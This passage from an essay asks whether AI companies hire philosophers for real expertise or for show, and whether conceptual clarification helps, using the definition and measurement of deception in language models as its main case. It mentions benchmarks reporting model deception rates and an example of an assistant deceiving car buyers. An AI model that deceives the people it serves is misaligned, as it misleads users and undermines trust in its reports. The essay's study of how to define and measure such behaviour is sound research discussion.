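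Nobody seems to know how many philosophers the companies employ. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) that the company had just hired "a whole bunch", but Sutherland couldn't get good numbers. Kagan, in *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, thinks the situation is less clear than recent news stories about a new career path suggest.

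Many people suspect that AI companies hire philosophers partly for show. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* describes the fear of "ethics-washing", in which a company employs ethicists to look responsible to the public. Crary (2026) makes the accusation in the title of a talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* replies that philosophers with ties to the industry have a conflict of interest and should disclose it, but that the conflict isn't significant, partly because most work in AI ethics is critical of AI. This is reassuring about the profession as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the few philosophers whose salaries depend on an AI company.

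Both motives could be real, so hiring is weak evidence of expertise. Suppose a company would have a 90% chance of hiring philosophers if they improved its models and a 60% chance if they improved only its image. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so news of the hiring should raise our confidence that philosophers improve the models from 50% to only 60%. Companies also choose unusual philosophers. Levinstein already worked on decision theory and the philosophy of AI, so hiring him shows little about what an average philosopher could do. Universities may be less selective. Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads* (2026) says that more than 20% of job advertisements in philosophy now mention AI. It predicts many weak appointments because few philosophers have real expertise in the area.

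### Is clarification as modest as it looks?

A definition can contain a controversial claim that readers accept without noticing. Defining deception in terms of what a model "considers false" assumes that models consider things true or false. The looser definition avoids this assumption, but the word "deception" still suggests guilt, so a reader who sees a 30% deception rate may think the model is lying when it is mostly overconfident. Gabriel's six targets are fairly neutral, but his proposal that people should look for fair principles instead of the true morality is not, because someone who believes that God has revealed the true morality may see no reason to compromise. He argues for the proposal openly, so readers can reject it and still use the six targets.

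People outside philosophy also clarify concepts. Much of the recent work on defining deception in language models appeared in technical papers, and *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* took its definition from psychology. Scientists and engineers have to define what they measure, and they find out quickly when a definition is unworkable. Philosophers can contribute many distinctions and counterexamples that other people would have to rediscover without them. The value of that contribution depends on how long the rediscovery would take, and engineers can also learn these distinctions by reading the philosophical literature themselves.

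Readers can also mistake clarity for evidence. The counts in the car dealer example are precise because the example is invented, and defining deception more carefully wouldn't show how often a real assistant deceives buyers. Carlsmith's calculation of the risk from AI could mislead readers in the same way, since dividing an argument into six clear premises doesn't make any of them more likely. A reader who finally understands an argument may find it more convincing, even though they have only learned what would have to be true for it to be right.

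These objections don't refute the modest view, but they mean it needs evidence. Some already exists. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposed a measure of deception based on "belief misalignment" and found that it matched human judgments better than four earlier measures. Agreement with ordinary judgments is a reasonable test of whether a measure captures what people mean by a word, but it doesn't show that philosophers were needed to find the measure.

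Researchers could test the value of clarification more directly:

- They could remove the cases of play-acting from a deception benchmark and see whether the new scores predict models' behavior in ordinary use better than the old ones did.
- Two teams that report different deception rates could classify the same answers under both definitions. If they then agreed about nearly every answer, their dispute was verbal. If they still disagreed, it was about something else, and the definitions had not resolved it.
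- A company could train one copy of a model on rules alone and another on the same rules with reasons, then compare how they handle cases that neither set of authors had considered.
- Several teams of engineers could write guidelines on manipulation, half of them with a philosopher and half with another colleague of similar ability. Independent raters would then apply each set to new conversations, and researchers would measure how often the raters agreed and how many harmful conversations they missed.

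The last experiment comes closest to testing philosophers themselves, because the other three could succeed even if engineers had done all the clarifying.
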